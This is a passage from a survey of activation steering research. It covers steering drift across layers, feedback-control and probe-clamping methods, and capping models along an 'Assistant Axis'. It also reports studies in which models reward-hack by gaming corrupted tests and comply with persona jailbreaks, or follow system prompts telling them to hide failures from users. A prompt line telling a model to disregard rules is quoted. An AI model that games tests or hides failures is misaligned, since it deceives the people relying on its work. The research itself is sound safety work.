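Vectors trained at nearly every layer worked about equally well, so an early vector might turn into the later layers' vectors as it passes through the network. Sinii and colleagues tested this by running the model with and without a vector and taking the difference between the residual streams at each later layer. This difference stayed somewhat consistent across tokens. Its cosine with the average difference was at least 0.8 one layer later and never fell below 0.3. But it soon became nearly perpendicular to the vectors trained at those later layers.

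Perpendicular vectors can still have the same effect, so this result alone does not show that the layers work differently. Sinii and colleagues also trained new vectors at layers 14 and 15 that had to be perpendicular to the originals, and neither matched the original's accuracy. They conclude that steering at different layers relies on different mechanisms. Even so, steering at different layers before the last produced similar average shifts at Qwen's output, with a cosine of at least 0.75 between any two. The last layer's shift had a cosine of only about 0.21 with the others.

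Other experiments often track a push only along its original direction, so they can miss this drift. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, added concept vectors to Llama 3.1 8B and found that the projection of the shift onto the added vector decayed exponentially over later layers. They describe the network as actively weakening the disturbance. But the projection also shrinks when a push turns toward other directions, and their own results show that a push can still have an effect after its projection has decayed. When they added a vector at layer 2 to the tokens of one of ten sentences and asked the model which sentence it was, the model answered correctly up to 88% of the time.

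When a steering vector was added in the second half of the network, the model guessed no better than chance. Hahami and colleagues suggest that too few layers remain to turn the signal into an answer. They also attribute the result partly to the weakening of the vector, but this fits less well because a vector added late passes through fewer layers that could weaken it.

Drift can also be systematic. In a model trained to detect steering, *Steering Awareness* (2025) tracked the shifts from 18 concepts held out of training. Between layers 28 and 41, the shifts all turned steadily towards a shared "detection" direction. Removing the five most important heads in any one layer changed the detection rate by less than 3%, so no small group of heads was responsible for detection.

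Some steering effects do seem to fade in later layers. *Subliminal Clocks* (2026) steered diffusion language models, which write a passage by refining all of it over many steps, by altering their internal signal for how far the process had gone. After steering at layer 6, probes in the final layers gave almost the same readings as in an unsteered run. Only steering toward extreme targets left a lasting difference.

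### Steering without the natural state

A steering vector might produce the right answer by putting the model in the state it would naturally reach on the task. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) tested this with Qwen changing verbs from present to past tense and Llama translating English words into Spanish. Each prompt contained ten worked examples and a query. In a shuffled version, the same answers appeared beside the wrong words, so "dog" might go with "gato". The natural change is the difference between the final token's activations on the correct and shuffled prompts.

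For steering, they averaged the outputs of selected attention heads over correct prompts to make a *function vector* and added it to the shuffled prompt at layer 7 in Qwen or layer 8 in Llama. They compared this with copying the final token's activation from the correct prompt. They measured the log-probability of the right answer minus that of an alternative. The table gives each edit's gain in this difference as a share of the gain from copying at every remaining layer.

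| Edit to the shuffled prompt | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Copy at the chosen layer and all later ones | 100% | 100% |
| Copy at the chosen layer only | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Add the function vector, scaled to the natural change | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Add the function vector at full strength | 54% | 82% |

The result in the first row is almost guaranteed, because copying at the last layer alone already gives the final token the same output as in the correct prompt. The failure of the natural activation is more informative. Copying it once did almost nothing, probably because the later layers still drew on the shuffled examples, whose tokens the edit didn't change. The vectors that did work were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. In these two cases, steering worked without recreating the state the model would have reached at that layer.

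The vector might instead start a process that rebuilds the state in later layers. To test this, Shih and colleagues added the vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. The effect survived only when they subtracted the vector late in the network. The model therefore needed the vector to stay in the stream through many layers.

Llama's response was specific to the vector's direction, since comparison vectors of the same length gave at most 8.5% of the reference gain. In Qwen, three vectors built from other activations gave 61 to 67% of the reference gain, more than the function vector itself, and a random vector gave 17.5%. The Qwen result is therefore weak evidence that the function vector represents the task. Both tests used one task and one layer, chosen because steering worked well there, and edited only the final token. A natural task state could still exist at other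 tokens or be spread over several layers.

A single edit to the activations can change a state that later computation uses. In another experiment, Shih and colleagues trained a model to follow a series of moves and write down the current state after each one. They then flipped part of the state in the activations at the token where later steps look it up, leaving the written text unchanged. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the edited state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When they changed the next move, the answer changed to match.

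### Compensation as a standing opposition

Removing an important component often changes the output less than expected because other components seem to take over its role. Researchers call this *compensation* or *self-repair*. In one well-known case, after researchers removed the attention heads that copy a name into GPT-2 Small's answer, "backup" heads appeared to copy the name instead.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such components do not react to the damage. They already oppose the removed signal in the intact model, and removing the signal releases that opposition. To test this, they had four models judge statements true or false. One or two MLP neurons, the *core*, carried slightly more than half of the verdict in each model. They set these neurons to values on a scale λ. At λ = 1 a neuron has its normal value, at λ = −1 it has its value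 on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and λ = 0 is halfway between. At each setting, they measured the contribution E of a later component to the correct verdict and fitted a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ.

A component with a negative slope γ is a *counterweight*, which opposes the core's signal, and one with a positive slope is a *relay*, which passes it on. Suppose own = 1 and γ = −3. The component contributes −2 in the intact model, against the verdict, and +1 when the core is set to its midpoint. It follows the same line in both cases, but an observer comparing only these two would think it had changed its behavior to repair the damage. In Gemma 2 9B, weakening and then reversing the core's signal moved one counterweight neuron's contribution from −2.1 to +3.9.

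Of 81 later components that the core could affect, 68 had a reliable slope, 52 of them counterweights and 16 relays. Lines fitted at three settings explained 65 to 91% of the variation in the components' contributions at two new settings, depending on the model. This is evidence against the idea that the components switch on only when the core fails. In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten testable heads followed the same pattern, all as counterweights. But the four-model experiment covers only one task and components chosen because they write words related to truth or falsehood, so the ratio of counterweights to relays may differ elsewhere.

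The same scale shows a problem with removing an activation by setting it to zero. If a neuron's value is 4 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, the midpoint is 3 and zero lies at λ = −3. Zeroing the neuron on the true statement therefore pushes it well past its value on the false one.

A counterweight opposes a steering vector in proportion to the vector's size. Ahmad and colleagues found that the responses levelled off beyond λ = −1, so very large vectors would meet proportionally less opposition. This could help explain why only extreme targets lasted in the diffusion models and why the effective function vectors were so long, though neither experiment tested for counterweights.

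### A feedback controller across layers

If later layers undo part of a push, one remedy is to measure the remaining error at each layer and correct it there. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, adapt the PID controller, a standard tool in engineering. The error r(k) at layer k is the average activation on texts with the desired behaviour minus the average on the texts they are steering. The push is

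u(k) = K_p r(k) + K_i [r(0) + … + r(k−1)] + K_d [r(k) − r(k−1)],

where the three constants K set the weight of each term.

The *proportional* term responds to the current error. Adding a difference-in-means vector at every layer amounts to using this term alone, which can leave a permanent error. Suppose the error starts at 4, and at each layer the push removes half of it and the layer then adds 1. The error falls from 4 to 3, then 2.5, then 2.25, and settles at 2, where the push removes as much as the layer adds.

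The *integral* term responds to the sum of past errors, so the push keeps growing as long as any error remains. With K_i = 0.25 in the same example, the error falls from 4 to 3, then 1.5, then 0. The accumulated sum is still large when the error reaches zero, so the error overshoots to −1.1 and oscillates before settling at zero.

The *derivative* term responds to the latest change in the error. When the error is falling fast, this term is negative and weakens the push, which limits the overshoot. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues saw the same three patterns in Qwen2.5 3B. The proportional term left a lasting error, adding the integral term removed that error but caused overshoot, and adding the derivative term reduced the overshoot.

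They compute each layer's vector on training texts with the earlier layers already steered, then keep the vectors fixed. The feedback therefore corrects the average drift but can't adjust to a particular prompt. The integral term adds up vectors from different layers, which makes sense only if a direction keeps roughly the same meaning from one layer to the next. This is plausible for difference-in-means vectors in the middle layers, which overlap enough, but not for the reasoning vectors, which are nearly perpendicular.

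On prompts that tend to draw toxic text, the full controller lowered the share of toxic continuations from 4.2% to 0.5% in Gemma 2 2B and from 5.8% to 0.7% in Llama 3 8B. Most of the reduction came from the proportional term, since the same layer-by-layer procedure with that term alone reached 0.7% and 1.2%. The remaining differences, 0.2 points in Gemma and 0.5 in Llama, are about as large as the reported spread across ten runs, so the benefit of the other two terms is uncertain. Scores on a general knowledge test fell slightly with the full controller, by 1.8 points in Gemma and 0.8 in Llama.

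### The smallest push that satisfies a probe

In *LiSeCo*, Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024) treat steering as a problem in optimal control, which looks for the smallest intervention that keeps a changing system within limits. They train a probe at every layer to score a property such as toxicity from 0 to 1. Ideally, they would find the set of pushes θ with the smallest total squared length, Σ‖θ‖², that keeps every layer's score within a chosen range. But each push changes the input to all later layers, so finding that set exactly is impractical. They instead solve the problem separately at each layer, which keeps every score in range but may use more total push than necessary.

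The solution for a single layer is a short formula. If the probe's score is σ(W·x), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function and W the probe's weights, then an activation x that scores above the upper limit α gets the push

θ = [ln(α/(1−α)) − W·x] W / ‖W‖².

The lower limit works the same way, so the two limits act as a cap and a floor on the activation's projection onto the probe's direction. An activation already in range doesn't change. With α = 0.005 and ‖W‖ = 2, the cap is about −2.65, so an activation with a projection of 1 moves by −3.65 and one at −3 doesn't move. If a later layer undoes part of the push, the next edit restores only that part.

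The guarantee covers the probe's score, not the text. Lower limits made the text less toxic and less negative, but even the strictest setting did not eliminate toxicity or negativity. Cheng and Amo Alonso also compared sets of layers when switching text from English to Spanish. Each cell gives the average probability that the output was Spanish, followed by the output's perplexity.

| Layers steered | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B |
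|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer only | 0.78 / 9.0 | 0.46 / 11.1 | 0.57 / 8.6 |
| Layers before 8 | 0.80 / 14.1 | 0.46 / 10.7 | 0.76 / 19.5 |
| Layer 8 onwards | 0.99 / 11.0 | 0.92 / 10.6 | 0.99 / 11.8 |
| All layers | 0.99 / 21.5 | 0.96 / 10.4 | 0.98 / 41.8 |

Steering from layer 8 onwards gave nearly all of the effect without the large rise in perplexity that the early layers caused in Llama and Mistral. The single-layer tests covered only the first, middle and last layers, so another single layer might have come closer to this result.

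### Choosing the language a model writes in

In *Target-Language Generation in Multilingual Models*, Michaelov, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) ran a fuller comparison on output language. They gave models a short story in one language and steered them to write its last sentence in another, without instructing them to switch. An output counted as a success only if a classifier identified it as the target language, its meaning was closer to a plausible ending than to an implausible one, and a simple word-sequence model scored it as about as predictable as normal writing in that language.

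They first tried three methods on Llama 3.2 1B: LiSeCo, difference in means, and the difference between the activations for the two languages' names. They applied each method at one layer and at every layer from a starting layer to the last. Averaged over all settings, LiSeCo at many layers and difference in means at one layer clearly beat the other four combinations.

As with the persona questions, that ranking partly reflects the total amount added. The vectors were added at the same strengths, from 0.5 to 8 times their natural length, at one layer or at many, so adding at many layers meant a larger total. The comparison doesn't show how well adding at many layers would work if the total were held fixed. LiSeCo avoids this problem because, like any clamp, it adds little once earlier edits have worked.

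Michaelov and colleagues then tested the two best combinations on eight other models and twelve language pairs. LiSeCo did better on five models, difference in means did better on EuroLLM and Gemma 3, and there was no clear difference on Qwen 3. LiSeCo was also easier to set up. With one setting for all models, it beat difference in means on five of the eight, even though difference in means used the best layer for each model.

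In EuroLLM, LiSeCo worked only when the target was English or when switching from English to Spanish. Its failures suggest a problem with its probes. Each probe may separate its two languages along directions that have little influence on which one the model writes. A probe trained on only two languages also has to classify every other language as one of them, so an activation can fall on the target's side of the boundary without representing the target. Cheng and Amo Alonso had found a likely example in Gemma 2, which often wrote French or Portuguese when steered from English towards Spanish on unfamiliar kinds of text.

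## Capping the Assistant persona across a band of layers

With LiSeCo, the user picks the limits on each layer's projection. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) instead derived a minimum projection from a model's recorded responses and applied it at several adjacent layers. They wanted to keep models in the role of the *Assistant*, the helpful character that developers train chat models to play. In simulated conversations, the models stayed close to that role while helping with code but drifted away from it when users shared emotional troubles or pressed them about their own consciousness.

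### From role-play to an axis

The experiments used Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model played 275 roles, such as editor and ghost. For each role, it answered 240 questions under each of five instructions, giving 1,200 responses. It also answered the questions as itself, with neutral instructions such as "Respond as yourself" or no instructions. Another language model judged how fully each response stayed in character.

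For each role, Lu and colleagues averaged the residual stream over all tokens of the responses that were fully in character. The *Assistant Axis* at a given layer is then a difference in means:

axis = (average of the default responses) − (average over the roles).

Averaging over so many roles cancels most of what is specific to any one of them, such as a pirate's vocabulary, and leaves what they share. A high projection therefore means that the model is answering in its usual persona, and a low projection means that it is playing another role.

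The role averages alone, without the default responses, give a direction similar to the Assistant Axis. They differ most along a line that runs from bards and ghosts to evaluators and consultants. The default Assistant sits almost at the consultants' end, and the line's cosine similarity with the Assistant Axis was above 0.71 at each model's middle layer.

The axis is only an indirect measure of harmfulness. Lu and colleagues had models play a role in the first turn of a conversation, then sent a harmful request in the second. The first turn's projection onto the axis correlated only moderately with the rate of harmful replies, at 0.39 to 0.52. The angel and demon roles lie about equally far from the Assistant, but models playing the demon gave more harmful replies.

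### A cap that works as a floor

Lu and colleagues call their method *activation capping*. At each capped layer, it changes every token's activation h by the rule

h ← h − v·min(h·v − τ, 0),

where v is that layer's axis, scaled to length one, and τ is the threshold. The table applies the rule to two tokens with v = (0.6, 0, 0.8) and τ = 4.

| | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| Activation h | (2, 9, 1) | (5, 1, 5) |
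| Projection h·v | 2 | 7 |
| min(h·v − τ, 0) | −2 | 0 |
| New activation | (3.2, 9, 2.6) | (5, 1, 5) |
| New projection | 4 | 7 |

Subtracting −2v adds 2v, so the first token's projection rises to the threshold while the second's stays the same. The rule therefore sets a minimum on the projection towards the Assistant. This also caps the projection away from the Assistant, which may explain the name.

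To choose τ, Lu and colleagues recorded projections for 912,000 samples of models answering as themselves or in another character. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of these projections, and the 25th gave the best balance between safety and ability. The percentiles probably count down from the Assistant end, because Lu and colleagues describe a 1st-percentile threshold as stricter than a 25th-percentile one. The 25th percentile also lies close to the projection of the average Assistant response. If the percentiles counted up from the role-playing end, about three quarters of the samples, most of them role-play, would be more Assistant-like than that average response.

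A floor τ near the Assistant's average must also raise many ordinary responses that fall slightly below it. These edits are small, since the floor never pushes a token past τ. Capping therefore intervenes more often than Anthropic suggests when it presents capping as a light-touch method that acts only when activations leave their normal range. Three of the five researchers work at Anthropic, and a fourth was a fellow there.

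A percentile also depends on the mix of samples, so adding more role-play to the recordings would move the threshold even if the model stayed the same. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) sets a similar floor at each layer midway between the tails of two distributions, one from responses that describe a concept in coherent English and one from responses that act the concept out. This floor depends less on the number of samples in each group, but it does depend on the most extreme samples.

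### Choosing the band

Lu and colleagues computed a separate axis for every layer of Qwen and Llama and capped bands of adjacent layers, varying the band's width and depth.

| | Qwen 3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 64 | 80 |
| Band widths tried | 4, 8, 16 | 8, 16, 24 |
| Spacing between band centres | 2 layers | 4 layers |
| Chosen band | 46–53 | 56–71 |

Both chosen bands begin about 70% of the way through the network.

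The safety test used 1,100 *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Each told the model to adopt a persona likely to comply, then made a harmful request. Without steering, the three models gave harmful responses to 65 to 89% of these prompts, but to only 0.5 to 4.5% of the same kind of requests without a persona. Capping lowered the rate for jailbreaks by nearly 60% according to the paper and by "roughly 50%" according to Anthropic's summary. Even a 60% cut would leave about a quarter to a third of the responses harmful, still well above the rate without a persona.

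Lu and colleagues used four benchmarks to test whether capping reduced a model's abilities: IFEval for following instructions (541 problems), MMLU Pro for general knowledge (1,400), GSM8k for mathematics (1,000) and EQ-Bench for emotional intelligence (171). They included EQ-Bench because they suspected that capping might weaken softer skills. They found no overall loss at the chosen settings, and some settings slightly improved some scores. However, they ranked settings by the sum of the percentage changes, so a gain on one benchmark could offset a loss on another. They also picked the best setting using the same prompts and benchmarks on which they report its results, which makes the figures somewhat optimistic.

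The researchers repeated the search using the direction along which the roles differ most instead of the Assistant Axis. Capping along this direction prevented fewer harmful responses, and the best bands tended to be earlier in the network. The best band therefore depends on the direction as well as the model. These runs used different software, which by itself lowered scores by 2 to 3%, so very small changes in benchmark scores mean little.

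Capping also changed how models behaved in longer conversations. In one, a user came to believe that Qwen was awakening, and mentioned that family members were worried. The unsteered model told the user, "You're not losing touch with reality." With capping, it hedged and guided the user towards healthier behaviour. Lu and colleagues replayed the same user messages with and without capping, so these examples don't show how real users would have responded to the capped model's replies.

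### Why one layer was not enough

Lu and colleagues say that they had to cap several layers at once to see useful effects. They give no scores for capping a single layer, and their narrowest bands had four layers in Qwen and eight in Llama. None of their experiments isolates why this was necessary, so any explanation is conjecture.

Capping sets a minimum projection and leaves higher projections unchanged, so capping a later layer can help only if some tokens are still below that layer's threshold after the earlier edits. Later layers might oppose the correction, as the counterweight neurons of Ahmad and colleagues opposed a signal in the intact model. They might also write the role back into the residual stream, because capping doesn't change directions perpendicular to the axis, including any that carry the instruction to play an insider trader. Or the axis might turn from layer to layer,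 so that a correction along one layer's axis has less effect along the next layer's.

In the same experiments, *adding* the axis at one middle layer substantially reduced harmful responses to the persona prompts, usually by redirecting the answer rather than causing a refusal. Any explanation therefore has to allow that a single-layer edit can work, at least when it is an addition.

Capping can raise an activation only as far as the threshold, but addition can move it further. Suppose a token's activation starts 2 below the threshold and later layers halve any change along the axis. Capping at one layer adds 2, of which 1 survives. Addition can add 4, so that 2 survive. Capping again at a later layer can also restore what the layers in between removed. This would explain why addition worked at one layer and capping needed several. Capping a single layer with a higher threshold would test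 this explanation, but Lu and colleagues report no such comparison.

Evidence from other experiments is mixed. *Steering at the Source* found that the direction for an "evil" persona turned sharply at one attention layer in smaller Qwen and Llama models and then stayed constant. If the Assistant Axis behaves the same way, turning would matter only for a band that includes such a layer. *Many Are My Names* (2026) steered at one layer and measured the shift along a similar axis at each later layer. How the shift changed with depth depended on which layer was steered. It did not simply grow or fade, so neither steady reinforcement nor steady opposition describes it well.

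The requirement may also be specific to this behaviour and these models, since Meek and colleagues capped a single layer in their experiments on reward hacking.

### English thresholds in other languages

Lu and colleagues calibrated their floor on English responses. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) repeated the axis extraction in 31 languages on Qwen 3 32B, using translations of 30 roles and 50 questions. Their smaller English sample gave almost the same axis as the published one, with a cosine similarity of 0.964.

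The cosine between the English axis and the axes for other languages ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish and averaged 0.743. Noise explains little of the difference for Swahili, since two extractions in Swahili had a cosine of 0.886 with each other. Alignment with English was higher for languages with a larger share of the pages in Common Crawl, a public collection of web text.

Yoo and colleagues then projected the model's average default activation in each language onto the English axis at layers 46 to 53 and compared it with the English thresholds. Averaged over those layers, the projection was above the threshold for English and below it for all 30 other languages. A floor calibrated on English would therefore shift the activations behind the model's ordinary answers in every other language, most strongly in those with the least web text. It is less surprising that all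 30 fell below the threshold if it lies near the English average, since a slightly lower projection would then be enough.

A low projection could mean that the model's default character in that language is closer to role-play. In line with this, successful jailbreaks moved the activations less far from the default in low-resource languages (5.7% of the residual stream's norm) than in high-resource ones (8.0%). But these averages cover only three low-resource and two high-resource languages.

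Differences in the norm of the residual stream could also contribute. At layer 32, the average norm ranged from 123 in Greek to 184 in Chinese, and an activation with a smaller norm has a smaller projection at the same angle to the axis. Chinese also had the highest default projection of the non-English languages, although its axis had a cosine of only 0.62 with the English axis. The floor in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* applies to the cosine between the activation and the direction, so differences in norm would not affect it.

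Yoo and colleagues measured where the default activations lie but did not run capping, so its effect on answers in these languages is unknown. Capping might damage ordinary text, or make the model safer by pushing it further towards the Assistant.

In a test of addition across nine languages, using a jailbreak that asks the model to play an amoral chatbot, steering towards the Assistant reduced the share of clearly harmful answers from 51% to 23% at the highest strength. The language of the axis made little difference. When steering away from the Assistant, the share of harmful answers was 2.1 percentage points higher with a language's own axis than with the English one. When steering towards it, the only significant difference was 1.8 points, at the lowest strength. The English direction therefore seems to transfer better than the English threshold, and recalibrating the threshold τ for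 each language may matter more than extracting a new axis. Translation errors could affect all of these comparisons, because a language model translated the prompts and no native speakers checked them.

### A restored projection without restored behaviour

Capping rests on the idea that keeping the projection in its normal range keeps the behaviour normal. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, give a reason to doubt this. They collected 57 long sessions in which people had used AI coding agents, and placed excerpts before unrelated questions, such as which programming language the model prefers. A model might say it has no preferences after meaningless filler text of the same length, but name Python and explain why after a real session. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the answers from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully in the Assistant's usual manner). For Qwen 3 32B, real sessions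 lowered the score by 0.47 points on average.

To try to reverse the drift in Qwen, Ding and colleagues measured how far the session had lowered the projection onto the Assistant Axis at layer 32. They then added the axis back at that layer, at 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 times that drop. The projection recovered as they added more, but the behaviour score fell by 0.24 points, and its correlation with the projection was −0.80.

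Addition guarantees that the projection recovers at the steered layer, so the recovery does not show that later layers returned to their normal state. The negative correlation is weak evidence that steering made the drift worse, because with four doses, a rank correlation at least this strong, in either direction, would arise by chance a third of the time. Ding and colleagues also did not check whether the higher doses made the text less fluent, which could have lowered the scores. The scores depend on the judge too. On a Claude model, different judges disagreed about whether the average session caused any drift.

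The experiment shows that restoring the average projection at one layer does not necessarily restore the behaviour. Keeping projections above τ is therefore not enough to show that capping works. The model's answers also need checking, as Lu and colleagues did for harmful requests.

Ding and colleagues added the same vector to every token at layer 32, so their experiment did not test capping. The published capping method for Qwen raises only tokens below the threshold, and does so at layers 46 to 53. If a correction at one layer fades or later layers rebuild the drift, capping a band could succeed where this addition failed. The target behaviour was also different. Naming a favourite language is a change in manner, and the direction that separates the Assistant from a ghost or a pirate may have little influence on that change, even if it strongly affects compliance with a harmful persona.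 Capping layers 46 to 53 in the same coding sessions would help to separate these possibilities.

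## Capping and adding compared on reward hacking

Lu and colleagues capped bands of at least four layers. Meek and colleagues changed the behaviour of Qwen3.5-27B by capping only one of its 64 layers. They also tried addition and floors at the same layer on the same tasks.

The behaviour was *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on a measure of success without achieving the goal it is meant to measure. For example, a program might recognise its test cases and print the expected answers.

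### Tasks that only cheating can pass

ImpossibleBench takes ordinary programming problems and corrupts their tests, for instance by requiring two different outputs for the same input, so that no correct program can pass. A model can cheat, perhaps by writing a function that changes its output each time it runs, or it can submit an honest solution and fail.

Qwen worked as an agent, reasoning, editing files and running tests for up to 120 turns. Meek and colleagues ran each of 30 problems twice, for 60 attempts per setting. They also ran the original problems, with sound tests, to check whether steering damaged the model's ability to program. Without steering, Qwen cheated in 27% of attempts on the corrupted problems and solved 75% of the originals. The 27% depends on the choice of problems, since the model had cheated before on ten of the 30.

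As a control, Meek and colleagues added a list of principles against cheating to the prompt, without steering the model. Hacking fell to 2%, and the model solved 77% of the originals. Adding a sentence that told the model to make the tests pass and disregard any rule in the way undid most of this improvement. They treat that fragility as a reason to prefer steering, but they report no steered runs with the same sentence in the prompt.

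### Three directions at layer 35

Meek and colleagues edited activations only at layer 35, slightly past the middle of the model, and only on tokens the model generated while reasoning. They chose this layer because a difference-in-means direction separated hacking from honest reasoning best there. This test measures how well the direction detects hacking, so another layer might be better for steering.

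For the *difference in means*, a second language model labelled sentences in which Qwen headed towards a hack and sentences in which it declined to. Averaging each kind and subtracting the rest of the reasoning gave a hacking vector and a declining vector. These had a cosine of 0.35, although their meanings are opposed. Both kinds of sentence tend to come just before the model acts, so both vectors probably contain something like "about to act". If a and b are the two vectors scaled to length one, the steering direction u points along a − b, and

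(a − b)·(a + b) = 1 − 1 = 0.

The direction is therefore perpendicular to what the two vectors share. But u still has a cosine of −0.24 with a separately measured direction for nearing the end of a stretch of reasoning, so pushing the model away from hacking also pushes it slightly towards finishing its reasoning.

The *optimised* vectors came from training. Meek and colleagues collected 108 sentences in which the model committed to a hack and paired each with six replacements in which it declined and promised to submit honest work. With the model's weights frozen, they adjusted the vector to minimise

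Σ max(0, L − 5)²,

where L is −log(probability) summed over the tokens of a replacement, or −log(1 − probability) summed over those of a hacking sentence. An example stops contributing once its loss falls to 5, which keeps training from pushing some examples into incoherence. They trained one vector for addition and another for a cap.

The *specification* direction came from attempts where the prompt included the written principles. It is the average activation where the model's reasoning cited a principle, minus the average over the rest of its reasoning. Steering along it should encourage such reasoning when the prompt contains no principles.

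### Spikes in the projection

Before a hack, the projection onto u tended to rise in short spikes. Its maximum over the most recent tokens predicted a hack better than its mean did, so Meek and colleagues tried capping the projection.

Suppose the projections of four successive tokens are 1, 1, 1 and 9 in one passage and 3, 3, 3 and 3 in another, so both passages have a mean of 3. Capping the projections at 4 changes only the 9, which becomes 4. Adding −5 to every projection also reduces the 9 to 4, but it lowers the other seven by 5 as well.

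However, the caps that worked best did more than clip spikes. A cap on u at 0 left hacking at 10%, and hacking fell to 3% only with a cap at −8. Lowering the threshold makes the cap edit more tokens and move them further, and a cap below every projection would be a full clamp. The success of the low caps is therefore weak evidence about whether the spikes themselves cause hacking.

### Hacking, honesty and ability

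The table shows only some of the settings. If an attempt ended in neither a hack nor an honest submission, for example because the model never submitted anything, it counts in neither of the first two columns.

| Direction and edit | Hacked | Submitted honestly | Solved originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Principles in the prompt | 2% | 78% | 77% |
| Difference in means, cap at 0 | 10% | 67% | 75% |
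| Difference in means, cap at −8 | 3% | 72% | 77% |
| Difference in means, cap at −16 | 0% | 85% | 73% |
| Difference in means, add −2 | 3% | 80% | 72% |
| Difference in means, add −6 | 0% | 78% | 77% |
| Optimised, cap at −4 | 3% | 83% | 70% |
| Optimised, cap at −12 | 0% | 75% | 65% |
| Optimised, add 16 | 0% | 92% | 82% |
| Specification, floor at 5 | 22% | 50% | 82% |
| Specification, floor at 16.5 | 10% | 58% | 73% |
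| Specification, add 8 | 3% | 80% | 72% |

Adding the optimised vector gave the best result, with no hacks and 82% of the originals solved. But 82% is only four more solved attempts than the baseline's 45 out of 60, and this was the best of 20 steered settings, so it is not good evidence that steering improved the model's programming. The differences between the lowest hacking rates are just as uncertain, because two hacks in 60 attempts are compatible with a true rate of up to 10%, and none in 60 with up to 4%.

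Capping and addition did about equally well with the difference-in-means vector. With the optimised vectors, addition did better at all three strengths. Between 88 and 95% of submissions were honest with addition, compared with 75 to 83% with capping, and the model solved 72 to 82% of the originals, compared with 63 to 70%. Addition and capping used different optimised vectors, so the gap may come from the training as much as from the operation.

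Floors reduced hacking less than addition did along the same specification direction. Even the highest floor left hacking at 10%, while adding 8 brought it down to 3%. One possible reason, the reverse of the argument for caps, is that the model declines to cheat when its reasoning briefly moves far towards the principles. Addition raises those peaks, whereas a floor raises only the low points. Meek and colleagues tried floors only with this direction, so the result may not hold for other directions.

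Addition also did best outside programming. *School of Reward Hacks* is a collection of everyday requests that come with a measure a model can game. On 309 held-out prompts from it, the unsteered model hacked 42% of the time, and 4% of its answers were degenerate. Adding an optimised vector, retrained on replacements that only decline to cheat, lowered hacking to 12%, with 6% of answers degenerate. The strongest cap lowered hacking to 18%, with 8% degenerate. A larger addition lowered it to 6% but made 11% of answers degenerate.

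The difference-in-means direction seems to capture more than cheating on tests. Qwen wrote short stories in which the protagonist would lose something by being honest. Without steering, the protagonist lied in 33% of the stories. Adding 16 along u raised this to 56%, and subtracting 16 lowered it to 27%.

### How far each edit moves the activations

If capping and addition prevent hacking about equally well, the case for capping is that it should disturb the model less. Meek and colleagues measured the disturbance from a push of size c along a direction v as

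|c| √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v),

where Σ is the covariance of unsteered activations, a matrix describing how widely they spread in each direction. The square root converts the push into standard deviations, so a push counts for more along a direction in which activations rarely vary. They then averaged over all tokens, counting those a cap left alone as zero. A cap that moves one token in ten by 5 has the same average as adding 0.5 to every token.

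They conclude that capping perturbs activations less than addition does, but that can't hold at every threshold. Along u, a cap at −8 and an addition of −2 both left the hacking rate at 3%. Because both act along the same direction, the cap perturbs activations less than that addition only if it shifts them by less than 2 per token on average. The estimates of disturbance also come from five attempts per setting, compared with 60 for the hacking rates.

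Herbster and colleagues steered Qwen3.6-27B for honesty and, separately, for compassion. At the highest strengths, addition left the average projection roughly 50 standard deviations from the honest average and about 100 from the compassionate average. Their two selective methods stayed below about 15 standard deviations for honesty and near zero for compassion.

### Steering to a target, or to a mirror image

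*Steering to a target projection* is a floor with a separate target. It moves any token whose projection p falls below the boundary m between good and bad responses to

s = μ + ασ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the projections of good responses. *Mirroring* instead moves the token to

p + 2α(m − p),

which at α = 1 is its reflection in the boundary. The table applies these rules to three tokens, with the boundary at 2.

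| Edit | Token at −4 | Token at 1 | Token at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 5 | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| Floor at 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Target of 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Mirror, α = 1 | 8 | 3 | 3 |

The target rule treats tokens on either side of the boundary very differently. It moves a token at 1.9 to 6 but leaves one at 2.1 where it is. Mirroring barely moves tokens near the boundary, but it reverses the order of the tokens it moves, so the worst token ends up furthest on the good side.

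The strengths actually used were far greater than those in this example. For honesty, the target was 36 standard deviations above the honest average. These are standard deviations of whole-response averages, which vary less than single-token values, but the target is still well outside the range of ordinary honest responses. Mirroring for honesty used α = 4, which moves a token from 1 unit below the boundary to 7 units above it.

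Herbster and colleagues gave models a malicious system prompt that told them either to hide a failure from the user or to be dismissive of someone in distress, and steered one layer to counteract it. A language model scored the replies out of 100. Each cell gives the honesty or compassion score, then the coherence score.

| | Llama 3.3 70B, honesty | Llama 3.3 70B, compassion | Qwen3.6-27B, honesty | Qwen3.6-27B, compassion |
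|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good prompt, no steering | 93 / 95 | 81 / 94 | 94 / 95 | 83 / 95 |
| Malicious prompt, no steering | 24 / 94 | 25 / 88 | 31 / 94 | 20 / 91 |
| Fixed push | 75 / 89 | 78 / 87 | 80 / 93 | 71 / 95 |
| Target projection | 77 / 87 | 75 / 91 | 66 / 92 | 77 / 95 |
| Mirroring | 62 / 89 | 71 / 95 | 54 / 93 | 78 / 95 |

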